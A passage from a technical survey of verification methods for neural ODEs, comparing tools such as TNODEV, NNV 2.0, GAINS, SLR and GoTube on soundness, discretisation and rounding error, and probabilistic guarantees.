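The 14 proofs cover only six different properties, since each system had one specification and up to three successful runs. None of the properties was false, so the results do not measure how reliably TNODEV finds counterexamples. Sayed and colleagues themselves chose the safe sets for the spirals, and they widened the range of starting speeds in the cruise-control test because a single enclosure would otherwise have been enough.

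The results also do not show whether many loose boxes are better than one tight enclosure. On the nonlinear spiral, NNV 2.0 computed an enclosure a quarter as wide as TNODEV's in 4.2 seconds, while TNODEV's fastest complete proof took 10.8 seconds. Sayed and colleagues do not report whether NNV's enclosure fits inside the safe set. If it does, NNV could have proved the property in less than half the time.

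### Why splitting breaks down for images

Halving every pixel's range once in a 784-pixel image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, and no splitting rule can make that practical if most pixels matter. A budget of 5,000 enclosures covers 11 full rounds of halving, enough to halve the ranges of 11 pixels once each. If all 784 pixels contributed equally to the output's width, this would reduce that width by only 0.7 per cent.

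Verifiers for ordinary networks often split the activations instead, treating the positive and negative inputs of a ReLU neuron as separate cases. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this as far more efficient than splitting the input for high-dimensional inputs. Splitting activations helps little inside a neural ODE block. A tanh neuron is curved on both sides of zero, so fixing the sign of its input does not make it linear, and the linear blocks in the MNIST classifiers have no activations to split.

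Splitting the input remains practical when an image can change in only a few ways. If a single number controls the brightness of the whole image, a verifier can divide that number's range into 100 parts and check each one. Wei and colleagues' toolbox supports a related kind of input set, which contains all the blends of a few given images. They intend it for changes such as fog, rain and shadow.

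### The comparison on handwritten digits

Sayed and colleagues compared TNODEV with NNV 2.0 on CNODE-S and CNODE-M, two of the digit classifiers that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues introduced. They used the first 50 MNIST test images and let every pixel change by up to half a grey level, or 0.5/255 of the full scale.

Neither tool split the input set. NNV 2.0 has no splitting feature, and Sayed and colleagues turned off TNODEV's to keep the comparison fair. They also replaced mixed monotonicity, which had failed on these blocks, with the exact matrix solution. The experiment therefore compares boxes with star sets, but doesn't test the loop or the enclosure method that TNODEV normally uses.

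TNODEV also relies on NNV for most of the network, because it can't analyse ordinary layers itself:

- NNV carries a star set through the seven layers before the neural ODE block.
- TNODEV encloses this star set in a box, moves the box through the block, and encloses the result in a second box.
- NNV treats the second box as a star set and carries it through the last layer to get the ten scores.

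TNODEV has two modes for computing the box that enters the block. The tight mode solves linear programmes subject to all the star set's inequalities, while the fast mode leaves them out.

| Classifier | Method | Proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNODE-S | NNV 2.0 | 49 of 50 | 10.83 s |
| CNODE-S | TNODEV, fast mode | 29 of 50 | 2.20 s |
| CNODE-S | TNODEV, tight mode | 29 of 50 | 22.97 s |
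| CNODE-M | NNV 2.0 | 50 of 50 | 166.4 s |
| CNODE-M | TNODEV, fast mode | 30 of 50 | 0.83 s |
| CNODE-M | TNODEV, tight mode | 30 of 50 | 35.87 s |

The fast mode is about 5 times as fast as NNV on the smaller network and 200 times as fast on the larger one, but it leaves 20 more images undecided on each. The tight mode verified no additional images. Sayed and colleagues conclude that the loss happens in the block, not in the conversion before it.

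### Why a box loses information in a linear block

The two-dimensional example shows how this loss arises. The tightest box around its outputs is 0.102 wide in both coordinates. Suppose the next layer computes x₁ + x₂. A verifier that has only the box must assume that both coordinates can reach their highest values together, so it gives the sum a range of width 0.203. But a higher starting value of x₁ raises the final x₁ and lowers the final x₂. These effects partly cancel in the sum, so its true range has width 0.124. A star set gives this true range because it retains the relationship between the two coordinates.

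In the classifiers, the difference between two digits' scores is a weighted sum of 676 or 1,690 coordinates. The box treats these coordinates as independent, so it loses many more connections between them. The low rank of the blocks' matrices makes this worse because it links the coordinates strongly.

On representative images, the total width of the box grew by a factor of 6.9 in the block of CNODE-S and 8.4 in that of CNODE-M. The wider boxes are still the narrowest that contain all the outputs of each block for the box that entered it. The bounds become loose in the last layer, which combines the coordinates as if they could all take their worst values at once.

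Larger perturbations make the boxes useless. With changes of up to one grey level, TNODEV proved only 1 of the 50 images on each network, in both modes. For NNV, Sayed and colleagues cite 49 and 50 proofs from the 2022 experiments, although the 2022 results give 48 for the smaller network. They recommend NNV for larger perturbations. On these classifiers, then, TNODEV stops being useful somewhere between half a grey level and one.

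For smaller changes, a user could run TNODEV's fast mode on every image and then run NNV only on the undecided ones. At the average times in the table, this would take about 56 minutes for the 50 images on CNODE-M, compared with 139 minutes for NNV alone, and would still prove all 50. On CNODE-S, it would take 5.6 minutes instead of 9.

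## Does a proof about the continuous model cover the discrete computation that runs?

A vehicle's computer runs a numerical solver, which takes a finite number of steps and rounds the result of almost every operation. It can therefore only approximate the exact flow that verifiers such as CORA and NNV analyse.

A property proved for the exact flow can fail in the onboard program, as the scalar example f(x) = −x shows. For inputs in [0.8, 1.2], the exact flow never ends below 0.294, so a verifier can prove that the output is always at least 0.29. A computer that takes ten Euler steps turns 0.8 into 0.279, which is below that bound.

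One way to cover the discrete computation is to bound the difference between the solver's output and the exact flow, then enlarge the enclosure by that bound. Another is to analyse the solver's steps and leave the exact flow out of the proof.

### How far can one Euler step be from the exact flow?

In *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, Sayed and colleagues compare a neural ODE at time 1 with the ResNet that has the same f and takes a single Euler step of length 1. They start from Taylor's theorem. In one dimension, every path x(t) has some time t* between 0 and 1 for which

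x(1) = x(0) + x′(0) + ½x″(t*).

Here x(0) is the input u, and x′(0) is f(u) because the path always moves with velocity f. By the chain rule, x″ = f′(x)f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian. Therefore

Φ(1, u) = u + f(u) + ε(u), with ε(u) = ½f′(x(t*))f(x(t*)).

The ResNet's output is u + f(u), so ε(u) is exactly the difference between the two models' outputs. We don't know t*, but x(t*) lies on the path, and the reachable tube contains every state on it. A bound on ½f′(x)f(x) over the whole tube therefore bounds the error for every input.

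This argument needs a correction when there are several state variables, because this form of Taylor's theorem holds for one coordinate at a time, and each coordinate may need a different t*. Sayed and colleagues use a single t* for the whole vector, which would put every error among the values that ½f′(x)f(x) takes on the tube. The rotation dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ is a counterexample. When it starts from (1, 0), every value of ½f′(x)f(x) has length 0.5, but the actual error, (−0.460, −0.159), has length 0.486.

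The integral form of the remainder repairs the proof:

ε(u) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) f′(x(s))f(x(s)) ds.

The weights 1 − s are never negative and integrate to ½, so the error is a weighted average of the values of ½f′(x)f(x) along the path. A convex set contains every weighted average of its points, so any convex set that encloses these values also contains the error. The box that Sayed and colleagues use in their experiment is convex. In the rotation example, the smallest box containing these values is about [−0.5, −0.27] × [−0.42, 0], and the actual error lies inside it.

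### Carrying a verdict from one model to the other

Let E be the box of errors, and let −E be the same box with all signs reversed. The sum of two sets contains every sum of a member of one and a member of the other. Then

neural ODE outputs ⊆ ResNet enclosure + E,

ResNet outputs ⊆ neural ODE enclosure + (−E).

If the sum on the right lies inside the safe set, the model on the left is safe. If not, the answer is "unknown".

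In the scalar example, f′(x)f(x)/2 equals x/2. The tube is [0.294, 1.2], so E is [0.147, 0.6]. The ResNet sends every input to 0, so the neural ODE's outputs must lie in [0.147, 0.6]. This proves safety for the safe set [0, 0.7] but is inconclusive for [0, 0.5], even though the true outputs don't exceed 0.442 and are therefore safe there too.

In the other direction, adding [−0.6, −0.147] to the neural ODE's enclosure [0.294, 0.442] gives [−0.306, 0.295]. This interval contains the ResNet's only output, 0. If the safe set is [−0.4, 0.4], for example, the interval lies inside it, which proves the ResNet safe.

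The ResNet outputs 0, so the actual errors are the neural ODE's outputs, which range from 0.294 to 0.442. E is about three times as wide because the bound must cover every t*, including the start of the path, where x is largest.

### The test on the attractor

Sayed and colleagues tested the method on the five-variable fixed-point attractor. The safe set restricts only the first two coordinates, to [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.85]. With CORA, they divided the tube into 20 zonotopes, enclosed the possible errors for each one, and put a single box around the results. They used this box with the ResNet's enclosure to prove the neural ODE safe, and with the neural ODE's enclosure to prove the ResNet safe. Some simulated outputs of the neural ODE fell outside the ResNet's enclosure, so leaving out the error would have given an unsound result.

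They compared their box with an earlier bound from *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022). For a single step, that bound is the largest size of ½f′(x)f(x) multiplied by (e^L − 1)/L, where the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast f can change. The largest error in the new box is 0.064. With L = 3.62, the multiplier is 10, so the earlier bound is 0.64. An error of up to 0.64 in either direction spans 1.28, which is longer than either side of the safe set, so the earlier bound could not have proved safety here.

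Sayed and colleagues also report that the earlier bound encloses about 16 million times the volume of theirs, or a factor of about 28 in each of the five dimensions. The multiplier accounts for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 2.8 arises because the earlier bound is a single number applied to every coordinate in both directions.

### What the bound leaves open

Like mixed monotonicity, the method needs a tube for the neural ODE. A user who verifies the neural ODE with CORA's tube already has CORA's enclosure of its outputs and gains little from the ResNet. The method can still tighten the output enclosure obtained from a crude tube. In the scalar example, the rough argument about velocities gave a tube of [−0.4, 1.2]. The corresponding error set is [−0.2, 0.6], and adding it to the ResNet's output of 0 gives an enclosure half as wide as the tube.

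The published method covers one residual block with smooth activations. Sayed and colleagues say ReLU should be possible, because the argument needs only bounded derivatives, but they leave both ReLU and networks of several blocks to future work. Several blocks are an obstacle. In an example from Sander and colleagues, the weights alternate between 1 and −1 from layer to layer, and each layer adds the square of its weight divided by the number of layers. The ResNet adds 1 to its input in total, but a differential equation that interpolates smoothly between the weights adds only ⅓. This gap stays the same however many layers there are.

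A solver that takes many steps with one fixed f is easier to handle. For N Euler steps of length 1/N, the bound of Sander and colleagues becomes

error ≤ C(e^L − 1)/(2NL),

where C is the largest size of f′(x)f(x) on the tube. In the scalar example, L is 1 and C is 1.2, so the error is at most 1.031/N. With 20 steps it is at most 0.052. The exact outputs lie in [0.294, 0.442], so the computed ones lie in [0.242, 0.494], which proves the 20-step program safe for [0.2, 0.5], apart from rounding.

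### A finer solver can make the model worse

The exact flow may not be the model that the developer trained. Training adjusts the weights so that the solver's output is right, and a coarse solver's output can be right when the flow is wrong. For example, if the task is to reverse a number's sign, the residual block with f(u) = −2u is correct because it outputs −u, but the exact flow of the same f outputs 0.135u, which has the wrong sign.

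Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found the same effect in trained classifiers. They trained neural ODEs with various step sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two artificial datasets, then tested each model with other solvers and step sizes. Models trained with coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when a more precise solver replaced the original one. On one artificial dataset, the computed paths crossed when the step length was ⅛ but not when it was 1/256. Exact paths cannot cross, so the coarse model did not approximate any flow.

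Below a critical step size, switching to another solver made no difference as long as the new solver was at least as precise. With Euler's method, the critical step size corresponded to between 9 and 16 evaluations of f per pass on MNIST, and between 17 and 33 on CIFAR-10. Ott and colleagues built a training procedure to find this step size. Every 50 iterations, it compares accuracy on one batch of data under the training solver and a more precise one. If the more precise solver does much worse, the procedure shortens the step. Otherwise, it cautiously lengthens it. On MNIST, the procedure averaged 9.8 evaluations and reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, against 96.5 per cent for the best model from a search over fixed step sizes.

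This check can reveal that a model depends on its solver, but passing it proves nothing about individual inputs, because a model can be equally accurate with two solvers and still misclassify different images with each. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee that any step size below a certain threshold keeps the path of learned dynamics within a prescribed error. The guarantee covers the combined error of the learned equation and the solver, and it requires an activation function smooth enough for the solver's order.

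For a model trained with coarse steps, the discrete computation is the right thing to verify. If the steps have a fixed length, this requires no new theory, because a verifier for ordinary networks can analyse them in sequence. Twenty Euler steps, for example, are twenty residual blocks with the same weights.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, for a class of discretised neural ODEs with only five state variables, deciding whether a path reaches a given region within a set number of steps is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Without a step limit, the problem is undecidable. These results concern exact answers in the worst case. A sound verifier that may return "unknown" can run much faster.

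### How GAINS follows an adaptive solver

Many neural ODEs use adaptive solvers, which choose each step length as they go. Such a solver computes the next state by two methods of different precision and divides the difference by a tolerance. It uses the result, δ, as an error estimate to set the next step length. Since δ varies continuously with the input, a box of inputs can produce infinitely many step sequences, which a verifier cannot check one by one.

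Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, solve this problem by changing the solver. Their tool, GAINS, comes from ETH Zurich, and a workshop paper, *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022), introduced it. The modified solver starts from a fixed step length and can then only multiply it by a whole number α, keep it, or divide it by α. In the experiments, α is 2. For a solver of order p, the rule is:

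- If δ is at most α^(−p), accept the step and multiply the step length by α.
- If δ is larger than that but at most 1, accept the step and keep the length.
- If δ is above 1, reject the step, divide the length by α and try again.

The number of possible sequences is now finite but still grows exponentially with the final time, so GAINS stores them as a graph. Each node is a pair (t, h), the current time and the next step length, together with bounds on the state. Suppose the solver starts at (0, ½) and the bounds on δ allow it either to keep the step length or to reject the step. GAINS then adds the nodes (½, ½) and (0, ¼). From (0, ¼), an accepted step can lead to (¼, ¼), and from there a step followed by a doubling leads to (½, ½), which is already in the graph. GAINS merges the two routes by enlarging that node's bounds to cover both.

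Merging keeps the number of solver steps to analyse proportional to the square of the final time, up to logarithmic factors. The graph can have at most about 280 nodes when the final time is 1 and the step length is 0.02, the shortest in the experiments.

Boxes alone would not capture how coordinates depend on each other, so GAINS also computes linear bounds. It works backwards through the graph from the final state, replacing each quantity with linear upper and lower bounds in terms of earlier ones, until only the block's input remains. Where routes separate, it gets several bounds for the same output and must find one that holds for every route.

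For example, let the input z lie in [0, 1]. Suppose one route gives y ≤ z and another gives y ≤ 1 − z. A bound that holds on either route must be at least as large as the maximum of the two, which GAINS rewrites as

max(z, 1 − z) = z + ReLU(1 − 2z).

Existing verifiers can bound ReLU by a straight line. Here 1 − 2z lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(1 − 2z) is at most 1 − z, and the combined bound is y ≤ 1, the best possible linear bound in this example. In tests on random problems with up to 75 dimensions, a method based on linear programming found tighter bounds but took around 100,000 times as long. Certifying one input can involve several hundred such problems with up to 512 dimensions.

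A proof must follow every sequence of steps the solver might take, because small changes to an image can alter those steps. For an ordinarily trained model on MNIST, Zeqiri and colleagues found changes of up to 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that made the solver choose a different sequence for 98.9 per cent of images. A proof that assumed the steps used for the clean image would have missed these cases.

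### Certified training and its results

GAINS can also train models so that its own proofs succeed. For each training example, it bounds the outputs over a box of inputs and computes the worst loss that these bounds allow. Using the full graph would take too much computation, so it samples a few routes through the graph, usually two to eight for images. The box grows gradually during training. Once it reaches full size, the training objective weights the ordinary loss by one third and the worst-case loss by two thirds, and adds a small penalty for wide bounds.

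The table shows results for the first 1,000 MNIST test images, averaged over three training runs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 or 0.2, which is 25.5 or 51 grey levels. "Withstood attack" is the percentage of images that the model classified correctly under a strong attack, and "certified" is the percentage with a proof.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Withstood attack, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | Withstood attack, 0.2 | Certified, 0.2 |
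|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| On attacked images, up to 0.11 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 59.4% | 0% |
| GAINS, up to 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% |
| GAINS, up to 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 84.5% | 79.7% |

Without certified training, GAINS proved robustness for none of the images at these perturbation sizes, so the model trained on attacked images may be robust on anywhere from 0 to 95.4 per cent of them at size 0.1. Certified training made proofs possible but lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points.

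Accuracy fell further on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, from 88.6 per cent with ordinary training to 71.5 per cent with the stronger certified training. That training gave proofs for 55.0 per cent of images at changes of up to 0.15. On CIFAR-10, Zeqiri and colleagues certified 57.1 per cent of images, with 60.8 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, but only for changes of up to 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level.

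These classifiers have a nonlinear ODE block with 512 state variables, compared with at most 12 in the nonlinear blocks that NNVODE analysed. But NNVODE did not need specially trained models, so the results do not show which tool gives tighter bounds on the same network.

GAINS had its strongest results on data that arrive at irregular intervals, which suit neural ODEs best. Zeqiri and colleagues used PhysioNet, which holds 8,000 intensive-care records with 35 measurements taken at uneven times, and predicted each patient's last readings without the preceding 24 hours of data. They counted a prediction as robust if changes to the inputs could raise its error by no more than 10 per cent plus 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, in units of one standard deviation for most measurements, certified training raised the share of predictions proved robust from 0 to 68.0 per cent, while the average error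 rose only from 0.512 to 0.515. Stronger training raised the share to 89.4 per cent, with an average error of 0.537.

A GAINS proof applies to the modified solver when it runs with the tolerance and starting step used in the proof. The guarantee no longer holds if an engineer later installs a different solver. Using the modified solver seems to have little downside, since Zeqiri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and a standard adaptive solver.

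### What rounding does to a proof

Even a proof about the solver's steps usually treats each addition and multiplication as exact, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. This rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the network's.

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding error by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The tool described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) does this, but only on CPUs, and users can turn it off to save time. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a verifier that ignored rounding error.

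Even if the verifier rounds carefully, its proof doesn't cover the network that runs on board. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a computed sum depends on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed at once.

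They used this to hide faults in an MNIST classifier. One version had 98.11 per cent accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics card, fell from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time instead of in batches of ten. All eight verifiers they tested missed the precision-triggered fault and the hardest of the order-triggered faults. None of the eight was a neural ODE tool, but the argument applies to any proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

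These faults require someone to tamper with the weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested untampered networks with a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. He found false certificates for three ordinarily trained 32-bit image classifiers, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in total size, which are far too small to matter. His search found none at the usual test sizes. In 16-bit arithmetic, which uses less memory, false certificates appeared for changes thousands of times larger, between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

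Murray then built a certifier that bounds the effect of rounding and subtracts that bound from the margin. It lost few certificates on most of the models he tested. His theory excludes tanh and sigmoid, whose computed values are themselves rounded, so it would have to be extended to cover the tanh networks common in neural ODE benchmarks.

If rounding shifts the state by at most r in each of N fixed Euler steps, the total shift is at most rN(e^L − 1)/L. Shorter steps reduce the discretization error but increase this bound, because they increase N. In the scalar example with 20 steps, r is below 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding moves the output by less than 0.000004, and the earlier proof for the safe set [0.2, 0.5] still holds.

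In 16-bit arithmetic, r can reach almost 0.0006, and the bound on the total shift is about 0.021. Adding this shift to the earlier interval [0.242, 0.494] raises its upper end to about 0.515, above the limit of 0.5, so the proof that relies on the exact flow fails. Analysing the 20 steps directly still proves safety. Without rounding, the steps together multiply each input by 0.3585, giving outputs between 0.286 and 0.431. Widening that interval by 0.021 on each side gives [0.265, 0.452], which lies inside the safe set.

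## What do guarantees with high probability offer instead?

The verifiers described so far aim for enclosures that hold with certainty. A group at TU Wien gives up that certainty to get tighter enclosures over longer time horizons. Its methods simulate many paths and compute a ball that contains every possible path with a chosen confidence, such as 99 per cent. Gruenbacher and colleagues set out the theory in 2020 as Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), and a tool called GoTube followed.

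### A search for the farthest path

The input set is a ball with centre x₀ and radius δ₀. SLR simulates the path from the centre and then, at each time t of interest, looks for the path that has moved farthest away from it:

m* = the maximum of ‖Φ(t, x) − Φ(t, x₀)‖ over all x in the ball.

A ball of radius m* around the centre's path contains every state the model can reach at time t. SLR also stretches this ball into an ellipsoid to fit the set more closely. Because the flow maps boundaries to boundaries, the farthest path starts on the surface of the input ball, and SLR searches only there:

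1. Pick a random point on the surface and simulate its path.
2. Unless an earlier cap (step 3) already covers the point, follow the gradient to a nearby starting point whose path ends as far out as possible.
3. Draw a cap around each visited point x, with radius r = (μm̄ − d(x))/λ. Here d(x) is the distance that x's path ends from the centre's path, m̄ is the largest such distance so far, and μ is a tolerance slightly above 1. The number λ bounds how much the flow can magnify distances within the cap.
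4. Stop when the probability that some cap covers the farthest point reaches 1 − γ, where γ is the accepted chance of error. Report a ball of radius μm̄.

Suppose m̄ is 0.2 and μ is 1.1, so the reported radius is 0.22. A sample that ends at distance 0.15 is 0.07 short of that radius. If λ is 2.5, its cap has radius 0.07/2.5 = 0.028, and no path that starts inside the cap can end beyond 0.22. If any cap covers the farthest point, the reported ball is large enough.

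If every cap covers at least a share p of the surface, then N random caps all miss the farthest point with probability at most (1 − p)^N. The number of samples that guarantees the chosen confidence is

N = ln(γ) / ln(1 − p).

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. With μ = 1.1 and a single λ for the whole ball, the caps closest to the farthest point have at most a tenth of the ball's radius. For caps of that size, 99 per cent confidence requires 143 samples in two dimensions and about 4 trillion in twelve.

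### What GoTube changed

The 2020 paper contains proofs but no experiments. In *GoTube*, Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) report that their implementation of SLR was impractically slow, even on a simple model of a steered car. One of the main obstacles was SLR's use of interval arithmetic to compute λ.

GoTube drops the gradient search, simulates large batches of paths in parallel on a graphics card, and estimates the magnification from samples. For each sample, it solves the equation for the derivative of the flow and gets the magnification λₓ at that point. It compares these values across samples to estimate Δ, a limit on how quickly the magnification changes from place to place. The cap radius then solves

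λₓr + Δr² = μm̄ − d(x).

With λₓ = 2 and Δ = 10, the sample above gets a cap of radius 0.030. The samples may have missed a region where the magnification changes faster, so Δ is only probably large enough. GoTube divides its error allowance between this risk and the risk that no cap covers the farthest point.

### Why the wrapping effect does not arise

SLR and GoTube carry only points, not sets, from one time step to the next. At each time, they build a new ball from the paths of the original samples, so an oversized ball at one step does not affect the next. In the pure rotation described earlier, every sample stays at its original distance from the centre, so with μ = 1.1 the reported ball is 1.1 times as wide as the input ball after one turn or a hundred.

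Loose bounds on the magnification make SLR and GoTube slower. In her doctoral thesis, *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*, Neubauer (2023) explains that an overestimate shrinks the caps in these methods, so they need more samples, whereas it makes a deterministic enclosure blow up in size. Neubauer, formerly Gruenbacher, is the lead author of both papers.

### Results against deterministic tools

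The main test used two neural controllers to balance a pole on a cart: a continuous-time recurrent network and a related design, the liquid time-constant network. Gruenbacher and colleagues compared GoTube with the deterministic tools Flow*, CAPD, LRT and their group's own LRT-NG. Flow*, CAPD and LRT failed in all four settings because their enclosures grew without limit. The table gives the average enclosure volumes for LRT-NG and for GoTube at 95 per cent confidence and μ = 1.1.

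| Controller | Time horizon | LRT-NG | GoTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 1 s | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Recurrent network | 10 s | Failed | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Liquid time-constant network | 0.35 s | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Liquid time-constant network | 10 s | Failed | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ |

In a system with 12 variables, a small difference in width makes a large difference in volume. In the first row, LRT-NG's volume is over 4 million times GoTube's, which corresponds to a ball only 3.6 times as wide.

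On the steered car, whose paths are chaotic, the deterministic enclosures grew uncontrollably at around 20 seconds. GoTube continued to 40 seconds at 99 per cent confidence, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computing. Its advantage was smaller on easy problems. On five classical systems with short horizons, GoTube had the smallest volume, or tied for the smallest, on three. On the other two, a robot arm and a model of a heart cell, LRT-NG's volume was about a third and less than a tenth of GoTube's, respectively.

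Deterministic tools have since produced better results on the cart-pole. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues computed enclosures for a 12-variable version over 2 seconds, twice as long as LRT-NG's, but GoTube's still cover 10 seconds.

### What the 99 per cent refers to

The probability describes the verifier's random sampling. Over many runs on the same model and input ball, with new samples each time, at least 99 per cent should produce a ball that contains every path. Any one ball either contains them all or doesn't. Neubauer stresses that the algorithm is the only source of randomness, since the system is deterministic.

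A confidence of 99 per cent therefore does not mean that 99 per cent of inputs are safe, or that a vehicle will be safe on 99 per cent of its journeys. The method uses no data about the road or the sea. Conformal prediction, by contrast, uses recorded examples to bound a perception model's errors, so its guarantee is about data.

The figure also applies to only one moment in time, because both algorithms stop sampling at each time step once they reach the chosen confidence for that step. This does not imply the same confidence for the whole tube, although Gruenbacher and colleagues say that the SLR guarantee extends that far. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, all the balls would be correct only 37 per cent of the time. GoTube reuses its samples, so its errors probably coincide more often than independent errors would, but the only way to be sure of high confidence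 for the whole tube is to require higher confidence at each step. An error of 0.01 per cent per step gives 99 per cent confidence for all 100 steps and, by the formula for N, only doubles the number of samples.

GoTube's theorem is narrower than SLR's because it defines the maximum over m points in the input ball, not over every point. Neither method's confidence figure covers errors in the numerical solver that simulates the paths.

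### When the stated confidence is too high

The stopping rule has a more serious problem. Both papers use only the sizes of the caps to compute the probability that some cap covers the farthest point, as if size and position were unrelated. But a point whose path ends far out gets a small cap, so the caps tend to be smallest around the farthest point.

A 12-variable example shows the effect. The input ball has radius 1, and the flow leaves the first coordinate unchanged while shrinking the other eleven almost to zero. Each path ends about |x₁| from the centre, the farthest distance is 1, and λ is 1 everywhere. With μ = 1.1, the reported ball is large enough only if some sample has |x₁| of at least 0.909, which happens about once in 60,000 samples. Most samples have a much smaller |x₁| and therefore get large caps. These caps raise the computed confidence to 99 per cent after roughly 1,400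 samples, when the real probability that the reported ball is large enough is about 2 per cent.

The reported radius in this example is typically about 0.91, and only about one surface point in 60,000 leads outside the ball, but a safety proof requires the ball to contain every path. SLR would do better here because its gradient search leads from almost any sample to the farthest point. Its convergence theorem is also unaffected, because it counts only the smallest possible caps, but that calculation requires trillions of samples.

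The published GoTube results may have this problem, depending on how unevenly the tested systems stretch the input ball. The experiments compare the balls' volumes and do not measure how often the balls contain every path, so a ball that is slightly too small would score better.

### Is any chance of a miss acceptable?

Sayed and colleagues argue that any non-zero probability of missing an unsafe behaviour is unacceptable in safety-critical systems, though they accept probabilistic methods for monitoring a system in operation and for statistical assurance. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues object that stochastic bounds provide no formal guarantee.

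The opposing argument is that certainty isn't available anyway, because cameras and computers fail at some rate. A safety case has to show that the combined risk is acceptable, and that calculation could include a verifier's chance of error if it is small and known.

A 1 per cent chance of error per enclosure is too large when there are many queries. A developer who certifies 1,000 input sets at 99 per cent confidence should expect up to ten wrong enclosures on average. If errors are independent and occur at the full 1 per cent rate, the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. At the same rate, a robot that computes ten new enclosures a second could average 360 wrong ones an hour.

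But the user can easily reduce the error by running the method three times with independent samples and keeping the largest ball. The result is then wrong only if all three balls are too small, which has a probability of one in a million. The chance of any error in the 1,000 certificates falls to at most 0.1 per cent. With six runs per query, the robot would produce fewer than one wrong enclosure in ten million hours on average, if it could complete the runs fast enough.

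This calculation works only if the 99 per cent is correct. In the 12-variable example, six runs would raise the real probability of success from 2 to about 13 per cent. The comparison with hardware is also limited, because a random camera fault usually affects one vehicle at a time, while a wrong certificate applies to every vehicle with the same software. However, a wrong certificate causes harm only if the model has an unsafe path outside the ball and a vehicle encounters it.

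Sayed and colleagues' tool does not guarantee zero risk either, because it does not bound the error of its numerical solver. The better objection to GoTube is that its stated probability of failure may be wrong, not that it is above zero.

Neubauer suggests combining the two approaches. A developer would obtain a 99 per cent guarantee in advance, and a deterministic tool such as LRT-NG would check for unsafe states during operation and hand over to a simple backup controller if necessary. She notes that LRT-NG would first need to be faster and that its computing time would introduce a new hazard.

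### The limit for image models

Sayed and colleagues' 2026 overview of tools for neural ODEs lists only two probabilistic ones, SLR and GoTube. Among the neural models whose size is given in the GoTube paper, the largest has 16 state variables. In that paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that dimension affects GoTube's performance exponentially, and they did not test it on an image classifier.

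The ball also doesn't match the usual robustness question well. If each of 784 pixels may change by up to ε, the smallest ball containing all the altered images has radius 28ε, so the verifier would have to cover many images that the specification excludes. The formula for N gives about 10²¹⁵ samples for 99 per cent confidence, even for a block with 676 state variables, such as the one in CNODE-S, and generous caps half as wide as the input ball.

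## Are neural ODEs robust by nature, and can training make them provably so?

Most verifiers analyze a trained model without changing it. If small changes to the input really do alter its prediction, a tighter enclosure cannot prove the model robust. In 2019, two groups reported that neural ODEs resisted noise and attacks better than ordinary networks, even without special training. Stronger attacks have since undermined much of that evidence. Training the vector field to make robustness provable has worked better, although it usually lowers accuracy.

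### The non-crossing argument

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, argued that neural ODEs are robust because their paths can't cross. In one dimension, a path that starts between two others stays between them, so the output for a slightly altered input stays between the outputs of its neighbours.

The non-crossing argument doesn't limit how far apart neighbouring paths end up. With dx/dt = 3x, no paths cross, but every gap grows about 20-fold in one unit of time. In two or more dimensions, neighbouring paths don't even confine a path between them, because it can go around them.

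If the vector field has Lipschitz constant L, the gap between two trajectories can grow by a factor of at most e^(LT) over time T. Yan and colleagues also give this bound, but consider L very difficult to control directly. Such a limit isn't unique to neural ODEs, since an ordinary network with finite weights and standard activations also has a limit on how fast its output can change. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that common solvers preserve an upper bound on the error from adversarial noise, though a weak one. Such a bound protects a prediction only if it is smaller than the margin between the top two classes.

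### The early experiments

Yan and colleagues paired each neural ODE classifier with a convolutional network that had about the same number of parameters and the same first and last layers. Between those layers, the neural ODE classifier had a neural ODE solved with ten Euler steps, while the convolutional network had residual blocks. The team attacked both with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input by a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a set limit.

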